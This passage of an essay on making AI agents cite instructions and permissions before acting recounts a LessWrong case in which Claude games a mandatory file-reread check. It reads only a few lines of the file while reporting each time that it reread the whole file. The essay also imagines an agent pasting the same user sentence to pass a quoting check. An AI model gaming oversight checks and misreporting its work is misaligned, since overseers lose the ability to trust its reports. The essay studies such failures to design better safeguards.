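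Breunig's account of another rule suggests a better remedy than quoting the rule alone. Anthropic had discouraged bullet points without giving a reason, and in Breunig's view this was partly why its models wrote dense paragraphs of short, clipped points that were effectively bulleted lists. The new version gives the reason that formatting can make a friendly conversation feel formal. A model that knows a rule's purpose can tell when it has followed the wording but missed the point. People who write instructions should therefore include the purpose where they can, and agents should quote it along with the rule.

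A check can also become a formality. *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a developer who set up an automatic instruction for Claude to reread a file of coding rules periodically. Claude found ways around earlier wordings, so the instruction became stricter. The later version required Claude to start by calling the file-reading tool, even if the file was already in the context window, and then to confirm in a fixed sentence that it had reread the file.

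Claude made the call every time, but it used a setting that limits how much of the file the tool returns. Seven successive readings returned 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines, and each time Claude reported that it had reread the file. The developer traced the habit to an occasion when the order to reread had fired twice in a row. Claude read the whole file the first time, apparently saw no point in reading it again, and used the limited reading from then on. When the developer asked about this, Claude replied that it had "optimized against the check", although a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

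The post illustrates the danger with an invented example of a deadly peanut allergy. The real file contained only rules about code. Commenters disagreed about whether to call the behaviour misalignment. One argued that an unexplained "MUST" looks to a model like needless bureaucracy, and that skimming was a fair use of its attention. Another thought that a model which finds its instructions excessive should tell the user and ask for an explanation. They disagreed less about the remedy, and the developer had also decided to state the purpose of the rereading, forbid partial reads and have Claude grade its own compliance.

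Quoting can decay in the same way. An agent could learn to paste the user's first sentence into the required field before every action, and the program would accept it each time. The software can prevent some of this by doing the mechanical part itself. In the LessWrong case, it could have inserted the rules into the prompt, so that Claude didn't choose how many lines to read. A reviewer can look for the rest. An agent that cites the same sentence for a search, a deletion and a payment has probably stopped comparing its actions with the instruction.

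The last objection is that checking every call takes too many tokens. A quotation takes few, but the search for it, the list of permissions and the comparison take more, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls. If each check takes 150 tokens, checking 200 calls takes 30,000. If only five of those calls are hard to undo, checking just those takes 750. An agent can read a file or run a search without this check, provided the user has given it access.

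A standing rule to quote before acting has drawbacks. It lengthens the system prompt, and Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic told The Decoder that the Fable 5 models "want a smaller system prompt" and that further instructions and examples no longer automatically improve results. A model that follows the rule literally might also quote its permission before opening each file. These are good reasons to put the check in the few tools that can do lasting damage. There it takes up no room in the general instructions and applies only when the agent is about to use one of those tools.
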